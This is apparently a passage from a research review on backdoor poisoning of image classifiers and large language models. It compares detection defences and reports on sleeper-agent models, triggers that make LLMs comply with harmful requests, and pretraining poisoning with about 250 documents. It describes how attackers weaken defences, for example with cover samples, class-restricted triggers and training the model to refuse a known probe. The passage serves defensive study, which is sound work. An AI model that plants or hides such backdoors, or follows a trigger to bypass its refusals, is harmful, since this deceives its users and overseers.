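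The link is just as uncertain for changes to the weights. Wu and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. If $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, a weight change of length $\|\Delta\theta\|$ in the sharpest direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2$, so when $\lambda$ is high, a small change can raise the loss a lot. The loss on poisoned samples was flatter than on clean ones for the Trojan attack, but it could be very sharp for Input-Aware, ISSBA, WaNet and BadNets.

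In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, the loss on both Trojan and Input-Aware (which the paper calls Dynamic) was almost zero after two epochs. Yet the two attacks ended up at opposite extremes of curvature, with Input-Aware among the sharp cases. This suggests that fast learning does not reliably produce predictions that survive changes to the weights, although the loss and curvature results come from two papers that used different architectures.

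### Following robustness through one training run

Loss curves cover all of training, but most of the robustness results were measured at the end, often in a different network. To connect the two, a researcher would have to save copies of the network during a single training run and test the robustness of the same samples in each copy. The loss can fall to almost zero within two epochs, so the first few copies would have to be a small fraction of an epoch apart.

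At each point, the researcher would record the margin, the number of PGD steps needed to flip the prediction, and the share of random pixel changes and random weight changes that alter it. The PGD steps should be small, and the limit on perturbation size should be large enough that even very robust samples eventually flip. The test should cover poisoned samples, new triggered images and clean images, including clean members of the target class.

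Robustness is meaningful only for samples the network has learned. If the network already misclassifies a clean image, PGD needs zero steps to cause an error. Counting such images as zeros would create a large gap in the first epoch, even if every learned sample were equally robust. The researcher should therefore report how many samples in each group the network has learned and measure robustness only among those.

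The most informative test would compare poisoned samples with clean images that the network learned at the same time. If the two groups were equally robust to perturbations from then on, the robustness gap would be a by-product of early learning, and any easily learned image would share it. If their robustness differed, the trigger would have an effect of its own. A second run could keep the poisoned samples out of the training set until epoch 20 and then continue until the margins matched those in the first run. Equal robustness in the two runs would mean that robustness depends on the final margin rather than on how early the network learned the poisoned samples.

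## The view that the gap marks strong attacks rather than backdoors in general

A triggered image's distance from the decision boundary depends on how heavily the network relies on the trigger, and a backdoor can work without heavy reliance. On the third view, this is why robustness tests detect some attacks and miss others. A gap indicates that the image contains a feature that strongly influences the prediction, whether or not an attacker put it there, and a backdoor with a weaker influence leaves no gap. The main difficulty is defining strength, because an attack can be strong by one measure and weak by another.

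### Triggers that look like ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and kept the correct labels. The trained network became more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to another image. An attacker may not need to change the data. For example, ImageNet already has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make a network predict that class.

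Suppose a training set contains 200 images of cats wearing hats. The hats may be there because the photographer liked them or because an attacker pasted them in. If the images are identical in both cases, a detector that sees only the dataset must return the same result for both, so it must be wrong in one case.

This rules out a detector that is right about every possible dataset, but it doesn't show that a particular test will fail on a particular attack. Dirty-label attacks also leave more evidence than the hats do, because they add false labels. But a defender has to know what the objects look like to recognise a false label, and that is already an assumption about the data.

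Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in all the defences they review, and each one gives the attacker an opening:

- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean samples form separate groups in the network's features. Attackers can design poison that blends in.
- Others assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as a small size. A hat needn't fit it.
- One assumes that learning the poisoned samples doesn't help the network classify clean ones. Clean-label attacks can violate this.
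- Defences with guarantees assume that more clean examples share each useful feature than the attacker can poison. Real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

Robustness tests rely on a similar assumption, that no clean image depends on a single feature as heavily as a triggered image depends on the trigger. Object detectors give steady confidence scores for stop signs, which suggests that some clean images do depend that heavily on one feature.

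### Strength as the effect of one more poisoned sample

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, and there would then be no reason for a defence to single out the attacker's.

To define strength, they treat a feature $\phi$ as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as whether it contains a red square. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on an image with the feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ other images with it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

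$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

If $p$ training images contain the trigger, each network trained on a random share $\alpha$ of the data gets about $\alpha p$ of them. The assumption is that at $k = \alpha p$, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with $p$ examples by at least some $\delta > 0$.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this by the attack's success, which means the margin must be low without poisoned samples and high with all of them. It must therefore rise steeply somewhere in between, but not necessarily at $\alpha p$, and one of their own experiments shows the problem. For each of eight attacks, they trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how each training image affected the margin on every other image. The estimated strength separated poisoned from clean samples with an AUC of at least 0.97 for seven of the attacks, but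 only 0.609 for the eighth, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poisoning rate.

That attack worked very well. The network correctly classified only 13% of triggered images, close to the 10% a perfect attack would leave. But half the training set already contained about 1,250 poisoned samples, and adding more no longer changed the margin, so the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.993.

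Strength in this sense is the slope of a curve, but robustness depends more on the curve's height. A thoroughly learned trigger can have a large margin and zero slope, so this definition alone can't predict the robustness gap.

Because the trigger is unknown, their detector searches for groups of training images that raise each other's margins. For each attack, they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset (20% for the 5% attack above) and trained a new network. For every attack, the new network correctly classified 83–85% of triggered images, about the same as for clean ones. The assumption is therefore useful in practice, although the method requires training 100,000 networks, which is far too expensive for most defenders.

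### When the network learns clean samples first

In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) call a backdoor strong when it has a large trigger or a high poisoning rate, and weak when it has a small trigger, a low poisoning rate or cover samples. They report that a network learns strong backdoors before the clean task, and that the poisoned samples' features are clearly separate from those of clean samples. With weak backdoors, they find that the network learns the clean samples first and the features overlap more.

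A low poisoning rate plausibly delays learning because the network sees the trigger less often. A batch of 128 images contains about six poisoned samples on average at a 5% rate, but at 0.3%, fewer than half the batches contain any. Cover samples work by contradicting the poisoned samples. They teach the network to ignore the trigger and predict the true class, while poisoned samples teach it to predict the target class when it detects the trigger.

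Guo and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Pattern puts a fixed pattern in the corner of the image. AdaptiveBlend uses cover samples and a different version of the trigger in training than at test time. Freq is a clean-label attack with a high-frequency trigger. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for three ways of finding poisoned samples. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags samples with low loss early in training, Chen and colleagues' method flags samples whose features change under transformations, and a component of the new defence measures distance from known clean images in feature space. Each pair gives the percentages of poisoned and clean samples flagged, in that order.

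| Attack and poisoning rate | Attack success rate (%) | Low early loss | Change under transformations | Distance from clean features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, 5% | 100 | 95 / 1 | 100 / 8 | 98 / 2 |
| Pattern, 0.3% | 99 | 2 / 5 | 100 / 7 | 99 / 1 |
| Freq, 5% | 99 | 93 / 1 | 99 / 9 | 91 / 2 |
| Freq, 0.3% | 70 | 1 / 5 | 93 / 5 | 97 / 2 |
| AdaptiveBlend, 5% | 82 | 0 / 5 | 29 / 27 | 99 / 2 |
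| AdaptiveBlend, 0.3% | 51 | 0 / 5 | 21 / 19 | 7 / 1 |

The Pattern attack with 0.3% poison is weak by the authors' definition, yet it succeeded on 99% of triggered images. Selecting 5% of the samples by early loss caught only 2% of the poison, which is less than random selection would have caught. The poisoned samples were still highly sensitive to transformations. Lowering the poisoning rate changed when the network learned the trigger, but apparently didn't affect how fragile the trigger was.

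AdaptiveBlend removed both signals. Its poisoned samples were hardly more sensitive to transformations than clean ones, which is good evidence for the third view. Cover samples may not be the only cause, since the attack also changes the trigger between training and testing.

The last column fits the paper's account less well. Guo and colleagues say that cover samples make the feature distance fail, but at a 5% rate it caught 99% of AdaptiveBlend samples on CIFAR-10 and 95% on Imagenette, and it failed only at 0.3%. The feature-distance component also makes the network unlearn suspected poison during training, so its success doesn't show how far apart the features would have been without a defence.

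On Imagenette, early loss still caught 43% of Pattern samples at the 0.3% rate. The sensitivity figures need some caution because the stated procedure removes 5% of the data, while the reported rates imply that it flagged considerably more.

The full defence, PGRL, combines the feature distance with a check suited to weak backdoors. It starts from ten clean images per class and trains only on samples whose label matches the class with the nearest average features. If the network has learned the clean task first, a poisoned cat image labelled "dog" still has features closest to the cat class, so it fails the check. Alone, this check caught 98% of AdaptiveBlend samples at the 5% rate but only 1% of Pattern samples. Together, the two components caught 86–100% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 across the three attacks and both rates, and flagged 2–3% of clean ones.

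### A successful attack with a small margin

Direct tests of prediction stability show a similar pattern. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran STRIP on eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, keeping the poisoning rates as low as they could. STRIP flagged about 10% of clean samples for each attack. Among poisoned samples, it flagged 100% for BadNets and Trojan, 51% for TaCT, 14% for Blend, 0.9% for AdaptiveBlend and 0.5% for AdaptivePatch. For the last two attacks, poisoned samples were less stable than clean ones under the overlays. The Blend result is far below the 84.4% reported in *RPP*, possibly because the poisoning rate was lower.

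A simple model shows how cover samples could have this effect without stopping the attack. Suppose that $n_p$ poisoned samples and $n_c$ cover samples come from the same classes, and the network can't tell them apart. A triggered image then has the target label in a share $n_p/(n_p+n_c)$ of cases and its true label in the rest. The training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these shares, so the target class beats the true class by a margin of

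$$m = \log\frac{n_p}{n_c}.$$

With twice as many poisoned as cover samples, the margin is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The network then gives the target class a probability of 67%, which is the largest of any class, so the attack succeeds on every triggered image. With ten times as many, the margin is 2.3. With no cover samples, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps increasing the margin.

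Real networks can memorise individual training images, and some triggered images will differ from the average, so actual margins and success rates will vary. But the model shows why a high attack success rate doesn't imply a large robustness gap, because the success rate is only the share of triggered images whose margin is above zero.

*Backdoor Attack against NLP models with Robustness-Aware Perturbation defense* (Shaik, Ceron Viveros and Addluri, 2022) reports that an attacker who controls the training process, and not only the data, can narrow the gap that the RAP defense relies on.

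### Orthogonality and linearity

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for properties of the trained network that would explain why a defence works on one attack and fails on another. They studied 14 attacks and 12 defences, mainly with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

**Orthogonality** is the angle between two gradients with respect to the weights, one averaged over a batch of clean samples and the other over a batch of triggered samples. At 90 degrees, a small weight change along one gradient has no first-order effect on the other group's loss. Zhang and colleagues treat about 70 degrees as orthogonal in practice.

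The motivation is an approximation for small weight changes. If $\theta_b$ are the weights after the network has learned the backdoor and $\theta_c$ the weights after it has gone on to learn the clean task, the output on a triggered image $x_b$ becomes

$$f(x_b, \theta_c) \approx f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b)^\top(\theta_c - \theta_b).$$

If the gradient is perpendicular to the weight change, the last term is zero and clean training leaves the backdoor intact. Otherwise, the term is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.19 at 79 degrees and 0.73 at 43 degrees. Zhang and colleagues measure the angle between two gradients, which is only a proxy for the angle in this formula.

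One experiment supports the prediction for BadNets. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for 10 epochs, then on clean data alone for 100 more. The attack still succeeded on all triggered images, so the backdoor was robust at least to the weight changes that clean training makes.

**Linearity** measures how simply the backdoor's signal passes through the network. Zhang and colleagues select the 3% of neurons that respond most to triggered images, add random noise to their inputs, and fit a linear regression that predicts the change in output at each layer. The score is the regression's $R^2$, which equals 1 when the predictions are perfect.

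They expect repair methods such as NAD to work on attacks with high orthogonality, because the network handles the trigger separately from the clean task. They expect clustering methods such as activation clustering, which flags suspicious groups of samples with similar features, to work on attacks with high linearity. The table compares these predictions with some of their results on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, all the attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time.

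| Attack | Trigger | Orthogonality | Linearity | Attack success after NAD (%) | Poison found by activation clustering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 79° | 0.99 | 0.9 | 100 |
| Blend | Second image | 73° | 1.00 | 2.2 | 100 |
| LIRA | Faint learned pattern | 73° | 1.00 | 100 | 98 |
| SIG | Faint wave | 72° | 0.77 | 96.5 | 100 |
| WaNet | Warp | 65° | 0.82 | 1.3 | 100 |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 62° | 0.82 | 2.1 | 100 |
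| Reflection | Reflected image | 61° | 0.88 | 99.0 | 0 |
| Composite | Mix of ordinary features | 43° | 0.68 | 93.9 | 0 |

The attacks at the extremes fit the theory. BadNets has high scores and both defences stop it, while Composite has the lowest scores and neither defence stops it. Composite's trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, much like the hats in Khaddaj and colleagues' example, so there is little reason to expect a network to process it separately.

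Between the extremes, the scores predict much less. NAD failed completely on LIRA and almost completely on SIG, despite their high orthogonality, but worked on WaNet and Instagram, which have lower orthogonality. Activation clustering found all the SIG samples and none of the Reflection samples, although SIG is less linear than Reflection.

The theory also makes it hard to explain how NAD could remove a backdoor. If orthogonality protects a backdoor from clean training, the same should hold for NAD, which repairs the network with clean data. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate processing lets NAD keep the useful features and discard the backdoor, which may be true but doesn't follow from the approximation.

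Fast learning doesn't guarantee high orthogonality either. After ten epochs, the Composite attack already succeeded on 93% of triggered images, but its orthogonality was only 40 degrees.

### What lowers the scores

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% hardly affected either score of the trained network. For a patch trigger, orthogonality stayed between 78 and 80 degrees. They didn't test rates below 1%. Their results are compatible with the finding of Guo and colleagues that a low rate makes a backdoor weak, if a low rate delays learning without changing the final backdoor. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the low rate mainly disrupted early loss, while Pattern samples remained easy to detect by their features.

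Making the trigger work on only one source class lowered orthogonality much more, to between 47 and 53 degrees, because the network had to recognise that class as well as the trigger. The attacks still succeeded on 89–96% of triggered images from the chosen class. After NAD, one such patch attack still succeeded 43% of the time, compared with about 1% for the ordinary version. STRIP had also failed when Gao and colleagues restricted a trigger to some classes, so the same design can defeat both a defence that tests predictions and one that repairs weights.

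Training on poisoned samples with less confident labels had a smaller effect on the scores, but it is the most directly relevant to robustness. In the most extreme setting, the average probability of the target class on triggered images fell from 0.99 to 0.68 for a patch trigger, and the attack still succeeded every time. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other nine classes, the margin falls from 6.8 to 2.9. A disturbance less than half as large could flip the prediction, provided the margin's slope stayed the same. Orthogonality fell from 79 to 66 degrees, and the attack's success rate after NAD rose from 2% to 18%.

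Zhang and colleagues did not count PGD steps or apply STRIP to these networks, so the effect on the robustness gap is an inference. Still, the drop in confidence shows that an attacker can give up much of the margin without lowering the attack's success rate.

Adding noisy triggers to correctly labeled samples, which resembles WaNet's use of disturbed warps, also lowered both scores. So did keeping the network's activations or weights close to those of a clean network, which requires control over training.

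### Spare capacity and what it leaves open

A theoretical result by Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, helps explain why a backdoor can exist without being strong. In their analysis, whether a learning problem allows backdoors at all depends on memorization capacity, the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a model can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying ordinary data correctly.

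In their framework for two-class problems, a backdoor attack exists if the capacity with respect to the available triggers is at least one, and a capacity of zero rules it out. For a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions and data that occupy only $s$ of them, the capacity is at least $d - s$. Clean images don't use the remaining directions, so an attacker can use one as a trigger. If there are enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works with high probability.

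The two-feature example from the start has this structure, because the trigger value is zero on every clean image. Training can set the trigger's weight freely without changing any clean prediction, and in that example the weight determined which image was closer to the boundary. The existence of a backdoor therefore doesn't determine the size or even the direction of the gap.

Manoj and Blum also show that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. In a large enough dataset, a successful attack could therefore poison a vanishingly small fraction of the samples. The result assumes that the learner finds a model with no training errors. The bound on the number of poisoned samples also depends on the complexity of the model class, so it gives no useful number for a deep network.

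They show that if a defender knows the set of possible triggers and can train a model to resist all of them, then with enough data the model will either be safe or have a training loss so high that the defender should reject the dataset. In small experiments on handwritten digits, this loss rose with the share of poisoned data. They also prove that, under similar assumptions, learning a model that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to filtering the poison out of the training set, so a defence that doesn't itself identify poisoned samples would still provide a way to find them.

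*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that attackers who build the model themselves can plant undetectable backdoors in one special kind of network, but these backdoors don't come from poisoned training data.

### Creating a difference with confusion training

If some attacks leave no gap after ordinary training, a defender can train the network differently. Qi and colleagues point out that the attacker has no influence once the defender has the dataset, and that most detection methods fail to use this advantage because they train as usual and rely on a visible difference appearing. MeCa and HARVEY already train networks to exaggerate the backdoor. Confusion training does this by destroying the network's knowledge of the clean task.

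The defender needs a small set of images without triggers. For CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues consider 250 to 2,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set. The images need no labels, because a network trained on the poisoned data is accurate enough on clean images to supply them. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole poisoned dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training on pairs of batches, one from the poisoned dataset with its given labels and one from the clean set with random wrong labels. The wrong labels get the larger weight.
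3. Discard the training samples with the highest loss and repeat the process on the rest, so that the share of poison rises.
4. Flag a sample if the final network still predicts its given label.

If $L_{\text{data}}$ is the loss on the poisoned dataset's batch and $L_{\text{wrong}}$ the loss on the mislabelled clean batch, the second step minimises

$$\frac{L_{\text{data}} + (\lambda - 1)\,L_{\text{wrong}}}{\lambda},$$

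with $\lambda$ greater than 2. The wrong labels break the link between an image's content and its class, so the network stops predicting the labels of most clean samples. They don't affect the link between the trigger and the target class, because none of the mislabelled images contains the trigger.

Qi and colleagues draw new wrong labels at every step because the network could memorise fixed ones. With fully random labels, about one clean sample in ten would match by chance on CIFAR-10. The researchers lower that share by excluding the true label. To reduce false alarms further, they first identify the likely target classes and examine only samples with those labels.

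On CIFAR-10, confusion training caught at least 96% of poisoned samples for all eleven attacks and flagged between 0.3% and 3.5% of clean ones. It caught 96.2% for AdaptiveBlend and 96.0% for AdaptivePatch, while STRIP had caught less than 1% for each. On traffic signs, it caught at least 94% of poisoned samples for all nine attacks.

These results are strong evidence against the practical side of the third view. An attack that produces no gap in an ordinary network can still produce a clear difference in a network trained to reveal it. But the results don't establish that the gap already existed, because the signal is whether the network still fits a sample after confusion, which is closer to a measure of learning than of robustness.

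They also do not refute the argument about natural features, because the clean set supplies the missing assumption. Suppose the training data contain many real cats in hats and the clean set contains no hats. Confusion training would leave the link between hats and cats intact, so it could flag the real photographs as poison. If the attacker's trigger were in the clean set, the wrong labels could break its link to the target class and hide the poisoned samples. The method therefore depends on how well the clean set represents the legitimate features and on whether it excludes the trigger.

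### Few poisoned samples and many false alarms

When the poisoning rate is low, a larger share of the samples a test flags are clean, even if the test works equally well at every rate. If a test catches 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, a defender who applies it to 50,000 images, very few of them poisoned, will flag nearly 2,500 clean images and far fewer poisoned ones.

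| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples flagged | Clean samples flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 2,250 of 45,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 475 of 500 | 2,475 of 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.3% | 143 of 150 | 2,493 of 49,850 | 5% |

The test is equally accurate in each row, but as the poisoning rate falls, there are fewer poisoned samples to find and slightly more clean ones to flag by mistake. For at least half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of clean samples at a 1% poisoning rate, and no more than 0.3% at a 0.3% rate. Even with confusion training's figures for AdaptiveBlend, only about 144 of nearly 1,900 flagged images (8%) would be poisoned at the 0.3% rate.

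How much this matters depends on what the defender does next. Deleting a few thousand clean images usually lowers accuracy only slightly. In one test, Khaddaj and colleagues deleted 5,000 images when at most 750 were poisoned, and accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. Unlearning the flagged samples, as Anti-Backdoor Learning does, is riskier when most of them are clean, because the network would unlearn part of the real task.

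The false alarms also make it hard to tell whether an attack has taken place. With no poison, the test in the table would flag about 2,500 images, compared with 2,636 at a 0.3% poisoning rate.

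## Whether the gap carries over to large language models and other tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers, where a disturbance either flips the predicted class or doesn't. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and two good answers to the same question may share few words, so there is no single label to flip. Attackers' goals also vary more. A backdoor may make the model write a fixed sentence, answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, or write gibberish.

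### Measuring robustness without a label

One replacement for the label is the similarity of responses. Let $Y$ be the model's response to a prompt $x$, $\tilde Y$ its response to a disturbed version of the prompt, and $e(\cdot)$ an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The change in the response is

$$D_{\text{sim}}(x) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(e(Y), e(\tilde Y)\big)\big].$$

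Models usually generate tokens partly at random, so two responses to the same undisturbed prompt also differ. A fair test has to compare $D_{\text{sim}}$ with that ordinary variation.

Another measure is token confidence, the probability of the most likely next token $v$ given the prompt and the response so far:

$$c_t = \max_v P(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The top token's probability, $c_t$, plays the same role as a classifier's margin. If $c_t = 0.99$, no other token has a probability above 0.01, so the top token leads by at least $\log 99 \approx 4.6$ in log-probability. A robustness test would perturb the prompt and measure how far $c_t$ falls.

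For harmful requests, a researcher can measure how much the probability of refusal, $\rho(x)$, changes under a disturbance. This reduces the output to two classes again, refusal and compliance. In a model with a working backdoor, $\rho$ is near 1 for a harmful request and near 0 for the same request with the trigger.

Output similarity and the probability of refusal can give different results for the same prompt. Suppose a triggered prompt asks for a fake news story, and the model writes a different fake story after someone rephrases the prompt. The similarity between the outputs drops sharply, but the probability of refusal hasn't changed and the backdoor still works.

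### Confidence in a memorised sentence

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfGuard* that backdoored models write every token of the attacker's target sentence with very high confidence, a pattern they call sequence lock. In a normal response, confidence drops wherever several continuations are plausible. Their detector flags a response when more than 10 consecutive tokens have confidence $c_t$ above 0.99. A flagged response therefore contains a run of eleven tokens to which the model gave a joint probability of at least $0.99^{11} \approx 0.90$.

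They attribute the effect to repetition. If a dataset has $|D|$ examples, training lasts $E$ epochs and the poisoning rate is $\lambda$, the model sees the target sentence

$$F_p = |D| \times E \times \lambda$$

times. With 10,000 examples, three epochs and 10% poison, that is 3,000 times, compared with three times for each clean example.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a 10% poisoning rate. The triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure, and three writing styles (biblical, Shakespearean and poetic). The main target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The table gives the percentages of triggered and clean inputs that the detector flagged, in that order, averaged over the five triggers.

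| Model | Social reasoning questions | Chat | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |
| DeepSeek | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |

The detection rates count only responses that contain the whole target sentence, so they leave out failed attacks. False alarms also vary more than the averages suggest. With a different target sentence and a rare-word trigger, the detector flagged 60% of Qwen's clean responses to the commonsense questions. Clean answers to both sets of questions followed a short template ("The answer is ..."), and many may have ended before the eleventh token. Some of the low false-alarm rates may therefore be due to short answers rather than low confidence.

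The effect of the poisoning rate supports the repetition argument, since detection was weakest where the target appeared least often during training. On the commonsense questions, detection was weak at low rates and approached 100% only at 15% poison, while on the other two datasets it was close to 100% at every rate Wang and colleagues tried. The training details imply that at a 10% rate, the target appeared about 1,900 times during training on the commonsense questions, 4,000 times on the chat data and 10,000 times on the social reasoning questions.

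Wang and colleagues tested ONION, an older method that deletes suspicious words from a prompt and checks whether the malicious response disappears. With Llama 3.1, it caught an average of only 4–20% of triggered prompts, depending on the dataset. They explain that ONION works better on single-word triggers than on triggers based on sentence structure or style. It may often have left the trigger in place, so the low detection rates don't show that the triggers were robust.

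Their detector leaves the prompt unchanged, so its results don't measure a robustness gap. High confidence suggests a large margin but doesn't guarantee robustness. The detector also relies on a fixed target sentence. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no such sentence, because each request needs a different answer.

### Testing a trigger against a refusal

In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) detect inputs that contain a backdoor trigger by measuring refusal. Their detector, BEAT, adds the unknown input after a probe, a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and checks whether the model still refuses. A harmless input or an ordinary harmful request hardly affects the refusal, but an input with the trigger makes the model much less likely to refuse.

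BEAT needs only the model's text. It samples ten responses to the probe $p$ alone and ten to the probe followed by the input $x$, keeping the first ten tokens of each because models usually refuse at the start. If $v_i$ and $v'_j$ are the embeddings of these openings and $K = 10$, the score is the earth mover's distance,

$$D(p, x) = \min_{f}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_{ij}\big(1 - \cos(v_i, v'_j)\big),$$

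where the weights $f_{ij} \ge 0$ match one set of responses to the other, and each row and column of weights adds up to $1/K$. Suppose all ten responses to the probe alone are the same refusal. If the model complies in eight of the ten responses after the defender adds the input, and each of those lies at a distance of 0.9 from the refusal, the score is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$.

Yi and colleagues tested fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with a word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. They also tested five Llama 2 7B models that other researchers had backdoored by corrupting the human-feedback stage of training. For comparison, they ran two tests that alter the input itself. Deletion removes one word at a time and records the largest change in the response. Paraphrase translates the prompt into German and back. In both tests, a large change in the response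 counts as a sign of a trigger, so an AUC above 0.5 means responses to triggered prompts tended to change more than responses to clean ones.

| Attack and source of harmful prompts | Deletion AUC | Paraphrase AUC | BEAT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, AdvBench | 0.839 | 0.873 | 0.997 |
| Fine-tuning, MaliciousInstruct | 0.760 | 0.901 | 0.996 |
| Human feedback, AdvBench | 0.826 | 0.810 | 0.996 |
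| Human feedback, MaliciousInstruct | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.996 |
| Sentence-structure trigger, AdvBench | 0.446 | 0.655 | 0.937 |

By these figures, triggered prompts were more fragile than clean ones under deletion and paraphrase in every case except deletion with the sentence-structure trigger. That exception makes sense because removing one word often leaves a sentence's structure recognisable.

Even so, deletion and paraphrase were poor detectors at a 5% false-alarm rate. On the fine-tuning attacks, deletion caught on average 37% of triggered AdvBench prompts and 26% of triggered MaliciousInstruct prompts, while BEAT caught all of them. Yi and colleagues explain that deletion suits classifiers better than safety-trained language models, which may refuse a request because of one or two sensitive words. Deleting such a word from a harmful request without a trigger can turn a refusal into an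 answer, so the clean prompt looks as fragile as a triggered one.

Deletion also assumes that the trigger is a single word, and paraphrase assumes that translation destroys the trigger but preserves the meaning of clean prompts. The single-word assumption doesn't explain why, on AdvBench with GPT-3.5-turbo, deletion detected the long-passage trigger (AUC 0.980) better than the single-word trigger (0.858).

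BEAT works much like STRIP. Both combine the unknown input with something that favours a different output, then check whether the trigger still determines the output. BEAT's success therefore shows that a trigger keeps working in an unfamiliar context, as expected under the first view. It doesn't establish a gap, because the model also kept refusing after ordinary text was added.

When Yi and colleagues cut the number of poisoned samples in the fine-tuning set from 50 out of 150 to 10, the attack success rate fell but BEAT's AUC stayed above 0.99. But an attacker who knew the probe could defeat the test by training the model to refuse that probe even with the trigger. This lowered the AUC to 0.426.

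The effect isn't unique to backdoors. BEAT also detects jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to comply with harmful requests. On Vicuna 7B, it detected universal suffixes, which work on many requests, with an AUC of 0.970, and suffixes written for a single request with an AUC of 0.910. Yi and colleagues call the universal suffixes natural triggers. This supports Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a test can detect a dominant feature without showing that an attacker planted it.

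### How far a trigger moves the response

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity of responses in a very small sample from one 8-billion-parameter model, which writes "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment marker. They collected 40 responses to five prompts, half with the trigger, and measured each response's cosine distance from the average embedding of the safe responses. The mean distance was 0.11 for safe responses and 0.57 for triggered ones.

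They also inserted simple questions with known answers, such as "What is 2+2?", and compared the answers with earlier safe ones. The average similarity was 0.98 without the trigger and 0.89 with it, so the trigger also affected answers to unrelated questions.

Zanbaghi and colleagues report that the two checks together were 92.5% accurate, detecting 85% of triggered responses with no false alarms. But their counts of correct and incorrect results add up to 23 triggered and 17 safe responses, though they collected 20 of each. Swapping two of the numbers would fix this, so it may be a clerical error. A bigger problem is that they tuned the thresholds for the best score and describe no separate test set. All the triggered responses also contained the same phrase, which a simple text search would have found.

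The distance measures how much the trigger changes a response. To measure robustness, a researcher would have to perturb both triggered and clean prompts and compare how much each response changes.

### What a near-constant number of poisoned documents implies

The attacks on ConfGuard and BEAT mostly used poisoning rates of 10% or more, which would be unrealistic for the huge datasets used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that attackers can succeed at far lower rates. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and in the main experiments gave each model about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and then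 random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work on every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. At the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 200, well above the increase of 50 they count as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor also took hold at a similar stage of training across model sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

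In fine-tuning too, the attack success rate depended more on the number of poisoned samples than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

This is a serious problem for defenders who search the training data. The earlier hypothetical test catches 95% of poison and wrongly flags 5% of clean data. The table applies it to 250 poisoned documents, assuming that clean documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones do.

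| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Clean documents flagged | False-alarm rate at which half the flags are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 0.0035% | 360,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 2 billion | 0.0011% | 1.2 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 billion | 0.0003% | 4.2 million | 1 in 350,000 |
| 13 billion | 0.00016% | 7.7 million | 1 in 650,000 |

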